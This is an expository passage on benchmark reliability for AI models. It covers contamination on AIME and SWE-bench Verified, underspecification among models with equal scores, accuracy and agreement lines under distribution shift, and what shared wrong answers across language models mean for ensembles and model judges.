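GSM8K is a weak check on the method, because a model can solve easy problems without having memorized the answers. Beyond-AIME is a better one, since scores should have dropped there too if the rewriting itself had made problems harder. Eleven of its 100 new versions just restated the original, but that could shrink any drop by only about a tenth. Experts also solved and accepted all 220 new competition items. The comparison between the two AIME years is less reliable, because each year has only 30 problems, and some may depend more than others on a lucky choice of numbers.

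In the two failures that Cheng and colleagues show in detail, the model solved the original problem, but when the numbers changed, it relied on a feature of its solution that no longer applied. One would expect this error from a model that partly remembered a worked answer.

All 16 models scored lower on the new AIME 2024 problems. Comparing the models with one another on the old problems could not have revealed this, because familiarity had raised every score. The models agreed partly because they had seen the same competition. But they kept most of their ability, and averaging 70 per cent on new competition problems takes much more than recall.

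New questions of the same kind are much better for detecting memorised answers than for detecting practice on that type of question. In the MuSR experiment, scores improved as much on the unseen half of the benchmark as on the half the model had practised on. A researcher who wrote new MuSR-style problems would probably have found the same high score and taken it as confirmation. Only a different kind of task can show whether the skill extends further.

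### Faulty tests and remembered repairs

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of how well language models fix software. It contains 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects. A model reads a bug report and changes the code, and hidden automated tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI, which had produced this version of the benchmark in 2024, published an audit of it on 23 February 2026. Over the previous six months, the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent.

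OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 problems that one of its older models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the set, mostly in the hidden tests. Some tests accepted only one way of writing the repair. In one case, the tests called a function by a name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct repair with a different name would fail. Others checked for functionality that the description had not asked for.

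That percentage applies to problems chosen because a model had trouble with them, so the figure for the whole benchmark is probably lower. Still, 59.4 per cent of 138 is 82 problems, or about 16 per cent of all 500. A model that failed all 82 could score at most 83.6 per cent, not far above the best result at the time. The slowdown near 80 per cent may therefore have been due to the test as much as to the models.

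A model can pass some of the faulty tests if it has memorized the original repair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required an option called "edit_only", which the problem description did not clearly call for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that a later release of the software had introduced an option by that name.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about the benchmark: GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each could reproduce the original repair, or exact details of the problem description, for at least some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini produced the repair and some of the description's wording. GPT-5 had access to the correct repairs and might have given hints, though another model checked the strongest cases for them. The exercise shows that all three models had seen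 some of the material, but it doesn't measure how much this raised their scores.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and urged other developers to do the same. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark itself, labels it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. An engineer with no knowledge of the original repair would often fail the faulty problems, so if models from several companies all pass them, the most likely explanation is that they were trained on the same source.

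## Do models with equal scores behave alike on other tasks?

Models with equal benchmark scores can behave very differently on other tasks, even when one team trained them all in the same way on the same data. In many experiments, a model's benchmark score has predicted its score on new material almost perfectly, but those experiments compared models whose scores varied widely, so their results are compatible with large differences between models whose scores are nearly equal.

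### One procedure, many different models

Kiehl's climate models matched past warming with different combinations of sensitivity and forcing. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, begin with a similar case from epidemiology. At the start of an epidemic, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, each infected person infects $\beta$ others per day and stays infectious for $D$ days on average. The number of infected people then grows at a daily rate of

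$$\beta - \frac{1}{D}$$

Early case counts determine this difference, but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately. A rate of 0.3 could come from $\beta = 1.3$ and $D = 1$, or from $\beta = 0.4$ and $D = 10$. In the standard equations, about 3 per cent of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 40 per cent in the second. D'Amour and colleagues found that models with the same fit to early data could predict peaks that differed by orders of magnitude, depending on the value of $D$ at which the fitting program started its search.

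They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with similarly good test scores. This causes trouble when the models differ in some way that matters to users. To look for such differences, they retrained several kinds of model many times, changing only arbitrary details such as the random starting weights. They then ran stress tests, which check specific behaviour the usual test does not cover.

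One experiment used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and 30 copies of BiT, a larger one first trained on another collection of pictures. The team tested them on ordinary ImageNet pictures, heavily distorted versions of them, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs showing objects in varied settings and positions. The spread in the table is the standard deviation across copies, in percentage points.

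| Test pictures | ResNet-50 accuracy | Spread | BiT accuracy | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

The scores of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. With 50,000 pictures, chance would produce a spread of no more than about 0.2 points. A copy's score on ordinary pictures was also a poor predictor of its score on the distorted ones. Two copies gave different answers for an average of 16 per cent of the ordinary pictures, but 51 per cent of those in ObjectNet.

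The team ran a similar experiment with BERT, an early language model from Google. They trained it five times from different starting weights, then trained each version 20 separate times to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 models did about equally well on the usual test, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 between their ratings and people's.

The researchers then compared sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with the same sentence about a man or a woman. Some models rated the doctor sentence as much more similar to the one about a man. Across professions, the correlation between this difference in similarity and the actual percentage of women in the job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the model. That correlation was only weakly related to the model's test score (rank correlation 0.21), so a developer could have chosen a less stereotyped model with little loss of accuracy.

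The problem also appeared in medical models. Ten copies of a program that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina varied more on pictures from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the usual test. Only 287 pictures came from the new type of camera, but sampling error alone would rarely produce so large a difference.

### A hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) had already reported a far wider spread in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They started with 100 copies of one pretrained BERT model and trained each on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The copies differed only in the starting weights of a small final layer and in the order of the training examples. They scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on new MNLI pairs, and two copies gave the same answer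 to 93.1 per cent of those pairs on average.

The team then tested the copies on HANS, a test of syntax made of sentence pairs on which common shortcuts fail. A model can often do well on MNLI by assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made of the same words. By that rule, "the doctor visited the lawyer" would imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, with the subject and object swapped, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Their results were reasonably consistent in five of the test's six main categories, so most of the variation came from one kind of mistake.

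*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later evidence that the copies had learned two distinct solutions. Some used syntax with moderate success, while others treated a sentence much like an unordered bag of words. The two groups lie in separate basins, meaning that if you gradually change the weights of a model in one group into those of a model in the other, you pass through settings that perform worse than either model.

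### Current models from different developers

BERT is tiny by 2026 standards, and few groups could afford to train a leading language model 100 times. Newer studies therefore tend to compare finished models or repeat only a short final stage of training.

In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) repeated a final stage of training for two families of models, Meta's OPT and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2. They trained each model on 128 sentence pairs from a collection called SNLI, then tested it on pairs from SNLI and seven other collections. In every collection, the task was to judge how two sentences are related, and guessing would score 50 per cent. The table gives the results for the largest model in each family, averaged over three runs.

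| Test | OPT 30B | OLMo 2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI, the training collection | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| RTE | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| ANLI | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |
| WNLI | 52.0% | 73.9% |

The two models score within 2 points of each other on SNLI, MNLI and RTE. But OPT is 16 points ahead on SciTail, and OLMo 2 is 20 points ahead on PAWS. A researcher who used only SciTail or only PAWS as a second test could have declared either model more reliable, depending on which dataset they picked.

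*Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar divergence among more recent models from Alibaba, Google and Meta when the text of their prompts is shuffled. On a set of tasks called Context, all five models scored between 96.5 and 100 per cent with normal prompts, but between 69 and 95 per cent after thorough shuffling. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 100 to 81 per cent, while Qwen3 14B fell only from 98 to 95.

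However, a test on which every model scores nearly 100 per cent can't show how far apart their abilities are. The larger of the three Qwen3 models kept more of their accuracy under shuffling, so a harder test with normal prompts might have separated them too. In the BERT experiments, by contrast, the copies had the same size and training data. The shuffling results show that equal scores can hide differences, but some of those differences may be in general ability.

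Well-known benchmarks can also fail to distinguish model families. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) examines published scores for eight open models and finds Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 nearly indistinguishable, although models often rank differently from one task to the next. It proposes comparing the models' internal activity instead. That comparison helps someone choose a model only if internal differences predict differences in the answers.

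### When a score does predict performance elsewhere

The evidence on the other side comes from a much broader range of models. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained and tested over 3,000 models, mostly image classifiers. These included neural networks and older statistical methods, and varied in size, training time and amount of training data. For each set of training pictures, the researchers tested every model on pictures of the same kind and on pictures that differed in some way, then plotted one accuracy against the other.

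The points often fell almost exactly on a straight line once the team had rescaled both accuracies:

$$\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{new}}) \approx m\,\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{usual}}) + c$$

Here $a_{\text{usual}}$ and $a_{\text{new}}$ are the accuracies on the usual and new tests, and $m$ and $c$ are the slope and offset of the line. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve: 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1 and 98 per cent becomes about 2. This stretches the scale near 100 per cent, where each further point is harder to gain. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, fitted a slope of 0.95 and an offset of −0.31 for the remade ImageNet test. On that line, a model that scores 76 per cent on the old test should score about 64 per cent on the new one, and a model that scores 86 per cent should score about 76.

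In Miller and colleagues' comparison, the line explained 99.6 per cent of the variation among 219 ImageNet models. Larger networks, longer training and more data from the same source moved models along the line but rarely off it.

The relation did not hold for microscope images of breast tissue, in which the models had to detect tumours. The models were also tested on images from a hospital that was not in the training data and used different staining and imaging methods. Models with 95 per cent accuracy on the usual images ranged from about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, to 95 per cent on the new hospital's images. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation.

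Adding random noise to pictures also weakened the relation, and the line then explained only 44 per cent of the variation. It explained 93 per cent when the noise had the same statistical structure as the pictures. Models first trained on other data sometimes followed a different line. This exception is important for language models, which have no common training set.

### Why the relation sometimes fails

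If most training photographs of birds show them in nature, a model can label them correctly by recognising either the bird or the background. The two rules give different labels only when the bird and background don't match, as in a photograph of a bird in the street. Teney and colleagues use this example to argue that a developer can't tell from the usual score which model will do better on new material without making further assumptions. Miller and colleagues show with their lines that a suitable assumption often holds in practice, and they suggest why it might.

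In the simplified setting, a picture is a long list of numbers, and a classifier gives each number a weight. Suppose new conditions shift the numbers in a direction unrelated to the weights. In a list of 100,000 numbers, a shift in a random direction will hardly affect any particular classifier's answers, so all the classifiers move close to the same line. Their departures from the line shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the list's length.

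A shift aimed at one model's weakness can hurt that model much more than others with equal scores. In another simplified setting, D'Amour and colleagues chose a small change to the inputs that roughly tripled one model's error but barely affected other models with the same usual error. HANS is closer to this case than to a random shift, because its designers chose sentence pairs that defeat known shortcuts. It can therefore separate copies of BERT that have similar scores on MNLI.

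Higher accuracy on the usual test can even go with lower accuracy on shifted data when no one has designed a test to target a weakness. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy training data, combined with features irrelevant to the task, can be enough to cause this reversal.

### Checking agreement without an answer key

The accuracy line is hard to use in practice because drawing it requires the correct answers for the new material. Baek and colleagues instead measured how often two models give the same answer, which requires no answer key. They tested hundreds of neural networks and plotted each pair's agreement on the usual material against its agreement on the new material.

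Whenever accuracy closely followed a line, agreement followed one too, usually with almost the same slope and intercept. The table compares the two lines for four kinds of new material. R² is the share of variation each line explains.

| New material | Slope, accuracy | Slope, agreement | R², accuracy | R², agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remade ImageNet test | 0.946 | 0.972 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
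| Later satellite images | 0.952 | 0.954 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 0.700 | 0.411 | 0.738 | 0.424 |
| Tissue from a new hospital | 0.373 | 0.381 | 0.263 | 0.226 |

A user can run several models on the usual and the new material and draw the agreement line. If the points lie close to the line, the user can use it to estimate a model's accuracy on the new material from its known accuracy on the usual material. Where the relation held, these estimates were within 2 percentage points of the true accuracy on average. If the points scatter widely, as they did for the tissue images, the usual score probably doesn't predict accuracy on the new material well.

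Baek and colleagues use the change in agreement between models from one kind of material to another to estimate the change in accuracy, without treating agreement as proof that an answer is right. No one has a complete explanation of why this works, and the matching slopes appeared only for neural networks. The method could also overestimate accuracy if the new material led most of the models to make the same mistake.

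### Tests of the relation in language models

Boglioni and colleagues tested whether a language model that does unexpectedly well on one unfamiliar test will do well on another. They saved copies of each model at intervals during its final training. For every copy, they calculated how far its score on an unfamiliar test was above or below the score expected from its accuracy on the training collection:

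$$e = s_{\text{new}} - f(s_{\text{usual}})$$

Here $s_{\text{new}}$ and $s_{\text{usual}}$ are the two scores, and $f$ is a curve fitted to the copies' results. The team then correlated these differences between pairs of unfamiliar tests. Some pairs had positive correlations and others negative, and the sign for a given pair could differ between models. The correlations were no stronger in larger models.

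This doesn't contradict the accuracy line, because the calculation removes the effect of the usual score. It shows that what remained after that was not a general ability to handle new material. The experiment covered only judgements about sentence pairs, and the researchers couldn't establish whether some of the tests had appeared in the models' earlier training data.

A model's size can affect whether its benchmark score is informative. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compares models' accuracy on benchmark questions with how consistently they answer reworded versions. Higher accuracy went with lower consistency among smaller models (correlation −0.51) but with higher consistency among larger ones (0.79). A consistent answer can still be wrong, so consistency is only partial evidence of accuracy on the reworded questions. Still, a user who had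 studied only one size group could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

Benchmarks disagree partly because some models have had more practice on a given task than others. For example, language models rank differently on two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) adapts each model to the task before scoring it, without using a separate training set, and the two rankings become considerably more alike.

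Other failures are harder to attribute to practice. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) tested models on tasks in constructed languages, which were difficult for them. One model had scored 95.3 per cent on HellaSwag, the common-sense test, and 87.5 per cent on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to. The researchers considered whether their tasks required a different ability, but rejected that explanation because they regard generalising from meaning as part of reasoning. They think it more likely that some established benchmarks don't measure what people think they measure.

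### How both sets of results can be true

A strong relation across many models can coexist with almost no relation among models with similar scores. Suppose that a model's score on a new task equals its benchmark score plus a departure that is unrelated to the benchmark score. The share of variation on the new task that the benchmark explains is then

$$R^2 = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + r^2}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the benchmark scores and $r$ is that of the departures. As in the earlier residual-spread formula, $r$ is the disagreement that remains among models with the same score. The next table compares a varied collection, whose benchmark scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, with a group of close competitors whose scores have a standard deviation of half a point.

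| Typical departure | R² in the varied collection | R² among close competitors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 5 points | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| 10 points | 0.50 | Below 0.01 |

Even when the benchmark explains 99 per cent of the variation across the whole collection, it explains only a fifth of the variation among the close competitors. The remaining differences are then only about a point, so choosing the wrong model matters little. If the remaining differences are 10 points, the benchmark still helps to separate strong models from weak ones, but a user choosing among the leaders could make a serious mistake.

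In D'Amour and colleagues' picture experiment, BiT scored 10 points higher than ResNet-50 on ordinary pictures and 36 points higher on pixelated ones, so scores on ordinary pictures were a correct guide to the better type of model. But they were nearly useless for predicting which of the 50 copies of ResNet-50 would do better on pixelated pictures.

Some of the measured difference between equally good models is noise. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) trained two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise sentences with the same meaning. The smaller model's test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation of its true accuracy was 0.21. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. Most of the variation between copies of the smaller model therefore came from which questions happened to be in the test,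 while copies of the larger model differed in true accuracy.

### Finding out whether a benchmark is informative

The most direct check is to test several models with nearly equal benchmark scores on the task itself. If they do about equally well, the benchmark is probably informative, at least for models of that kind. If one succeeds and another fails, the benchmark doesn't measure something that matters for the task. The models should come from different developers, since versions of one model may share strengths and weaknesses.

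The trial must be large enough to separate a real difference from luck. If two models each answer about 80 per cent of 200 questions correctly, a gap of up to about 8 points could easily be due to chance, assuming their errors are independent. So several hundred real examples would be more useful than a few impressive demonstrations.

The user should also check whether, across a wider range of models, higher benchmark scores go with better results, and whether this still holds among models of similar size. If the correct answers aren't available, the user can draw Baek and colleagues' agreement line, although the evidence for it comes mainly from image classifiers. When a particular failure would be serious, a test for that failure is more informative than another average score. For a medical program, that could mean testing it on images from a hospital whose equipment was absent from the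 training data.

A user with results for enough models could also adapt the benchmark to the task. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) starts with 4,364 models' answers to 21,065 questions and gives more weight to questions that help reproduce a chosen ranking of the models. In the experiment, that ranking was based on another program's ratings of the models' replies to a separate set of instructions.

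A fair check of such a method excludes the models used to set the weights. Even then, a good overall ranking might only reflect model size, since these models range from under one billion to over 70 billion parameters. Someone choosing between two leading models needs to know whether the adapted benchmark also ranks close competitors correctly.

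## What does it show when language models give the same wrong answer?

When two language models give the same wrong answer, they may have learned the same mistake, or the question may simply be misleading. A shared error is therefore weaker evidence of a link between the models than it looks. Researchers have found that language models share errors far more often than they would by guessing at random, but their comparisons don't separate the effect of tuning to the same benchmarks from other possible causes.

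Language models often give the same wrong answer to questions that nobody used to tune them. Kiehl's climate models, by contrast, agreed on past warming, the target they were tuned to match, but disagreed about climate sensitivity, which lay outside that target. A closer parallel is an error that most climate models share, such as leaving out the effects of aerosols on clouds.

Tuning to a benchmark rewards answers that match the key, so if the key is correct, tuning should remove shared errors on that benchmark. It could still create shared errors elsewhere by rewarding a shortcut that works on the benchmark but fails on other tasks. For instance, models chosen for their MNLI scores might all rely on matching words, and would then make the same mistakes on HANS.

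### How often unrelated models coincide

If two models both get a four-option question wrong, each has picked one of three wrong options. When those options are equally attractive, the two models pick the same one a third of the time. More generally, if a fraction $q_k$ of wrong answers goes to wrong option $k$, two unrelated models that are both wrong coincide with probability

$$P = \sum_k q_k^2$$

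With ten options, all the wrong ones equally attractive, this is one in nine. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers always coincide.

Wrong options are seldom equally attractive. If a quiz asks for the capital of Australia and offers Canberra, Sydney, Perth and Darwin, most people who get it wrong will probably say Sydney, even if they haven't copied from one another. The table shows how one tempting wrong option affects the chance that wrong answers match on a four-option question, assuming the other two wrong options are equally popular.

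| Share of wrong answers that go to the most tempting option | Chance that two wrong answers coincide |
|---|---|
| 33% | 33% |
| 50% | 38% |
| 75% | 59% |
| 90% | 82% |

Differences in question difficulty also make unrelated models fail on the same questions. Suppose every model gets the easier half of a test right and misses 40 per cent of the harder half. Each model then scores 80 per cent. Two unrelated models will both be wrong on 8 per cent of the questions, twice the 4 per cent expected from their scores alone.

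### Shared errors on two leaderboards

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers on two public leaderboards that use multiple-choice questions from MMLU. One is run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and the other, Helm, by Stanford University. For each pair of models, the team counted how often the two chose the same answer on the questions both got wrong.

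| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Average agreement when both models are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Agreement expected if wrong options are equally attractive | 13% | 33% |
| Pairs that agree more often than expected | 100% | 97.5% |

The baseline is lower for Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options. Both averages are well above their baselines, but tempting wrong options could account for much of the gap. Unrelated models would agree on 60 per cent of the Helm questions they both got wrong if about three-quarters of the wrong answers to each question went to one option.

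Differences in how often pairs of models agree are better evidence of a link, because every pair on a leaderboard answers the same questions. On Hugging Face, after allowing for other differences, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher when two models came from the same company and 8 points higher when they shared a base architecture. On Helm, two related Meta models, one of which can also process images, gave the same answer to 97 per cent of the questions that both got wrong.

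A few matches are harder to explain. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, a model from the company Writer, both missed about 22 per cent of the test's questions, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. Tempting wrong options could hardly produce such a close match, but the answers alone aren't enough to identify the cause.

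### Why better models may share more errors

More accurate models also agreed more often when they were wrong. On Helm, the fitted relation gives 60 per cent agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74 per cent if both are one standard deviation more accurate. On Hugging Face, where the team could also control for the models' size and architecture, the same increase in accuracy adds only about 5 percentage points.

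Kim and colleagues conclude that models' errors are converging as the models improve. They report that Goel and colleagues, in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues used a different measure, which adjusts for accuracy and accounts for the probability a model gives each option.

Even unrelated models can give the same wrong answers. A test might have 90 ordinary questions and ten traps, each with a misleading option or a faulty answer key. On the ordinary questions, the models' wrong answers would be spread evenly over three options, but on each trap every model would give the same "wrong" answer.

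Two unrelated models that each miss 40 per cent of the ordinary questions will both miss about 14 of them, and will give the same wrong answer to about five. Once the ten traps are added, the models agree on 61 per cent of the questions they both miss. If each model misses only 10 per cent of the ordinary questions, both will miss about one. Traps then make up nearly all the questions that both miss, and the models give the same answer to 94 per cent of those shared misses. The better models look more alike because they make far fewer of the mistakes that differ between models.

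Kim and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They note that some questions are harder than others, and that some wrong answers may be closer to the right one, so more accurate models may tend to choose them. Their measure doesn't account for either effect.

### Allowing for tempting options

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimated how tempting each wrong answer was from the models' own replies. They tested 38 models on ten families of benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and asked each question five times. For each of the 703 pairs of models, they used the wrong answers of the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question would coincide. They then calculated

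$$\kappa = \frac{A-E}{1-E}$$

Here $A$ is the share of cases in which both models give the same wrong answer, counting only cases in which at least one of them is wrong. $E$ is the share expected if the two models fail independently. A $\kappa$ of zero means the models share no more errors than expected, and the maximum is 1.

When Tieman and Markou grouped the pairs by how similar the models' writing was in meaning, the average $\kappa$ was about 0.14 in both the most and least similar groups. Tempting options alone therefore don't explain all the shared errors. But the expected share depends on each model's overall error rate, which doesn't account for some questions being harder than others. In the earlier example of a half-easy, half-hard test, unrelated models would have a $\kappa$ of about 0.09 if two wrong answers to the same question matched 60 per cent of the time.

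The correction can also remove too much. If all 38 models tend to give the same wrong answer because their training data contained the same false claim, the other 36 models' replies will show that tendency too, and the method will attribute it to the question.

Tieman and Markou's main result concerns differences between pairs of models. They collected 50 replies from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests and measured how much a compression program could shorten two models' replies by storing them together. Replies with similar patterns compress better together. The researchers also scrambled the replies and repeated the measurement to remove the effect of which characters each model used and keep the effect of their order.

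Models whose writing was less alike by this measure shared fewer wrong answers, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The rank correlation averaged −0.22 and was negative for all ten benchmark families, with a value of −0.34 for GPQA-Diamond. The models themselves, and not only the questions, therefore seem to affect which errors they share. The effect is modest, since the average correlation accounts for only about 5 per cent of the remaining variation in rank. It also depends on the scrambling step. With only accuracy held fixed, the uncorrected compression measure had a weak relation in the opposite direction (+0.10).

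Tieman and Markou chose their measure partly in response to Goel and colleagues, whose measure also counts agreement on right answers. They wanted to measure shared failures directly because a second model is useful as a backup mainly when the first one fails. On eight multiple-choice benchmarks, the two measures still ranked the pairs of models similarly once both were corrected for chance, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.98.

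### Forecasts and estimates

Open-ended questions don't present tempting choices, but they create another problem. Researchers usually measure a model's error by subtracting the true answer from the model's answer. Because they subtract the same true answer for every model, unrelated errors can look related.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to give probabilities for 568 settled yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. Leaving out 154 questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training raised the average to 0.78. Spiro concludes that the three models act as a single oracle with some noise.

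A correlation of 0.77 is less remarkable than it sounds. Suppose that half the events happen, and that two models' forecasts are unrelated to each other and to the outcomes, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The outcomes then have a variance of 0.25 and each model's forecasts a variance of 0.04, so the correlation between the errors is

$$\frac{0.25}{0.25+0.04} \approx 0.86$$

Two models with nothing in common could therefore have a higher correlation than the one Spiro found. Two perfect forecasters, for example, would have a correlation of 1, because both would always give the true probability and so make the same error whenever chance decided the outcome.

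The direction of the errors is better evidence. All three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points. Before the launch of ChatGPT, human forecasters on the site had shown a similar pattern of overestimation across five topics (correlation 0.87), and Spiro suggests that the models picked up these biases from human writing. But five topics is a small sample, and only 16 of the earlier questions were about technology, where both people and models were most overconfident. A few expected breakthroughs that happened not to occur could have made both look biased.

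The same difficulty affects a third test by Kim and colleagues, in which 20 models rated how well 60 résumés suited 30 jobs. The researchers rated 450 of the résumé-job pairs by hand and subtracted their ratings from the models'. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these differences correlated at about 0.65. If the models' ratings and the human ratings were all unrelated and varied equally, the correlation would still be 0.5.

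Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, addressed part of this problem by asking 15 small open models to estimate 529 quantities that people can only guess roughly, such as how much coffee people drink at a conference. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an answer ten times too high has an error of 1. The correlation between two models' errors across the questions averaged 0.83.

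Part of this correlation arose because all the models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the crossover typically at about two million. A cautious person with little information would do much the same. When Fortuna and Bertalanič removed this trend, the correlation fell to about 0.69. The models' estimates still tended to be too high or too low on the same questions, which is firmer evidence of shared error than the forecasting result. The models could have learned the same false facts, or the questions might lead almost anyone to overlook the same factor.

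### When the answer key may be wrong

A shared "error" may also be a correct answer that the key marks as wrong. What counts as an error affects much of the result in *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (Fukui, 2026). Fukui asked four models, from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek, ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 writing systems. The models got between 74.5 and 81.5 per cent of the 3,000 answers right, but all four were wrong on the same 172 questions. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be about five.

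In 75 of the 172 cases, the models answered that a script was used for religion, but the answer in the key was no. Fukui attributes this to all four models having learned from the same body of text, in which outsiders often describe unfamiliar scripts as sacred. However, a script counts as religious in the key only if religion is its main use, whereas the category is simply called "used for religion". Fukui accepts that another researcher could reasonably answer yes for the Mongolian and Manchu scripts, because people used them extensively to copy Buddhist texts.

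The key also lists Arabic as not using diacritics, although many readers would count its vowel marks as diacritics. A language model also helped build the key. Without the religion questions, 97 unanimous errors remain, so they don't explain the whole result. But Fukui doesn't test whether difficult questions or other faults in the key could explain the errors instead of shared text.

Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5 per cent of the answers in their key as possibly wrong. Removing those questions changed the models' average shared error per question by only 5.3 per cent, so errors in the key were not the main reason the models agreed in this experiment.

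### Votes, debates and judges

Shared errors limit what people can gain from consulting several models, whatever the cause. If the errors of $N$ answers have an average correlation of $\rho$, averaging them is worth about as much as averaging

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent answers. In the estimation experiment, repeated answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, so 30 answers were worth about 1.1 independent ones. For single answers from different models, the correlation was 0.59, which makes 30 answers worth about 1.7. These figures describe errors across the whole set of questions, and a group could do better on questions where its members' answers vary more.

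Fortuna and Bertalanič had five copies of a model answer each question, read one another's answers and revise their own twice. The spread of answers within a group fell by 93 per cent, but the group's final error was only about 2 per cent lower than the error of a single copy's first answer. A user who saw only the final answers could easily mistake this agreement for a sign that the estimate was reliable.

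Shared mistakes also make models less reliable at grading each other. Kim and colleagues used some models as judges, treating their answers as the key for scoring the rest. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was especially strong for models from the judge's own company. Judges also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because they sometimes marked those models' correct answers as wrong.

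In the same team's simulated job market, 20 firms each interviewed the quarter of applicants they ranked highest. If the firms ranked at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used different language models, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants may have been poor matches for the job, so the figure does not measure how many the models rejected by mistake.

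### What could cause the agreement

Knowing why models give the same wrong answer would help people decide what to change. New questions would help if the old ones were misleading, but not if the models had all learned the same falsehood.

| Possible cause | Closest evidence in the five studies | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Hard or misleading questions | Tieman and Markou estimate how tempting each wrong answer is | How much comes from differences in difficulty |
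| Faulty answer keys | Fortuna and Bertalanič remove suspect questions | Whether the result holds for other tests |
| Same company or architecture | Kim and colleagues compare related and unrelated models | Which shared part of development matters |
| Shared training text | All five are compatible with it | How agreement changes when the text differs |
| Training on another model's output | Some very close pairs are compatible with it | Whether those models were trained this way |
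| Shared benchmarks | More accurate models share more errors | Whether tuning or the remaining questions explain this |

Shared training text is a plausible cause, since developers draw on much of the same public web. Fukui argues that agreement among models from four companies points to the text rather than to any one company's design. But those companies may also use the same benchmarks, and they can train a model on answers written by another company's model, which could pass on its mistakes. Spiro adds that training on human ratings may push models towards similar habits, and leaves separating these causes to later work.

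On the leaderboards, models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but in the estimation experiment, models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others. The mix of causes behind shared errors may differ between tasks, or the estimation experiment, which was smaller, may have had too few models to show a family effect.

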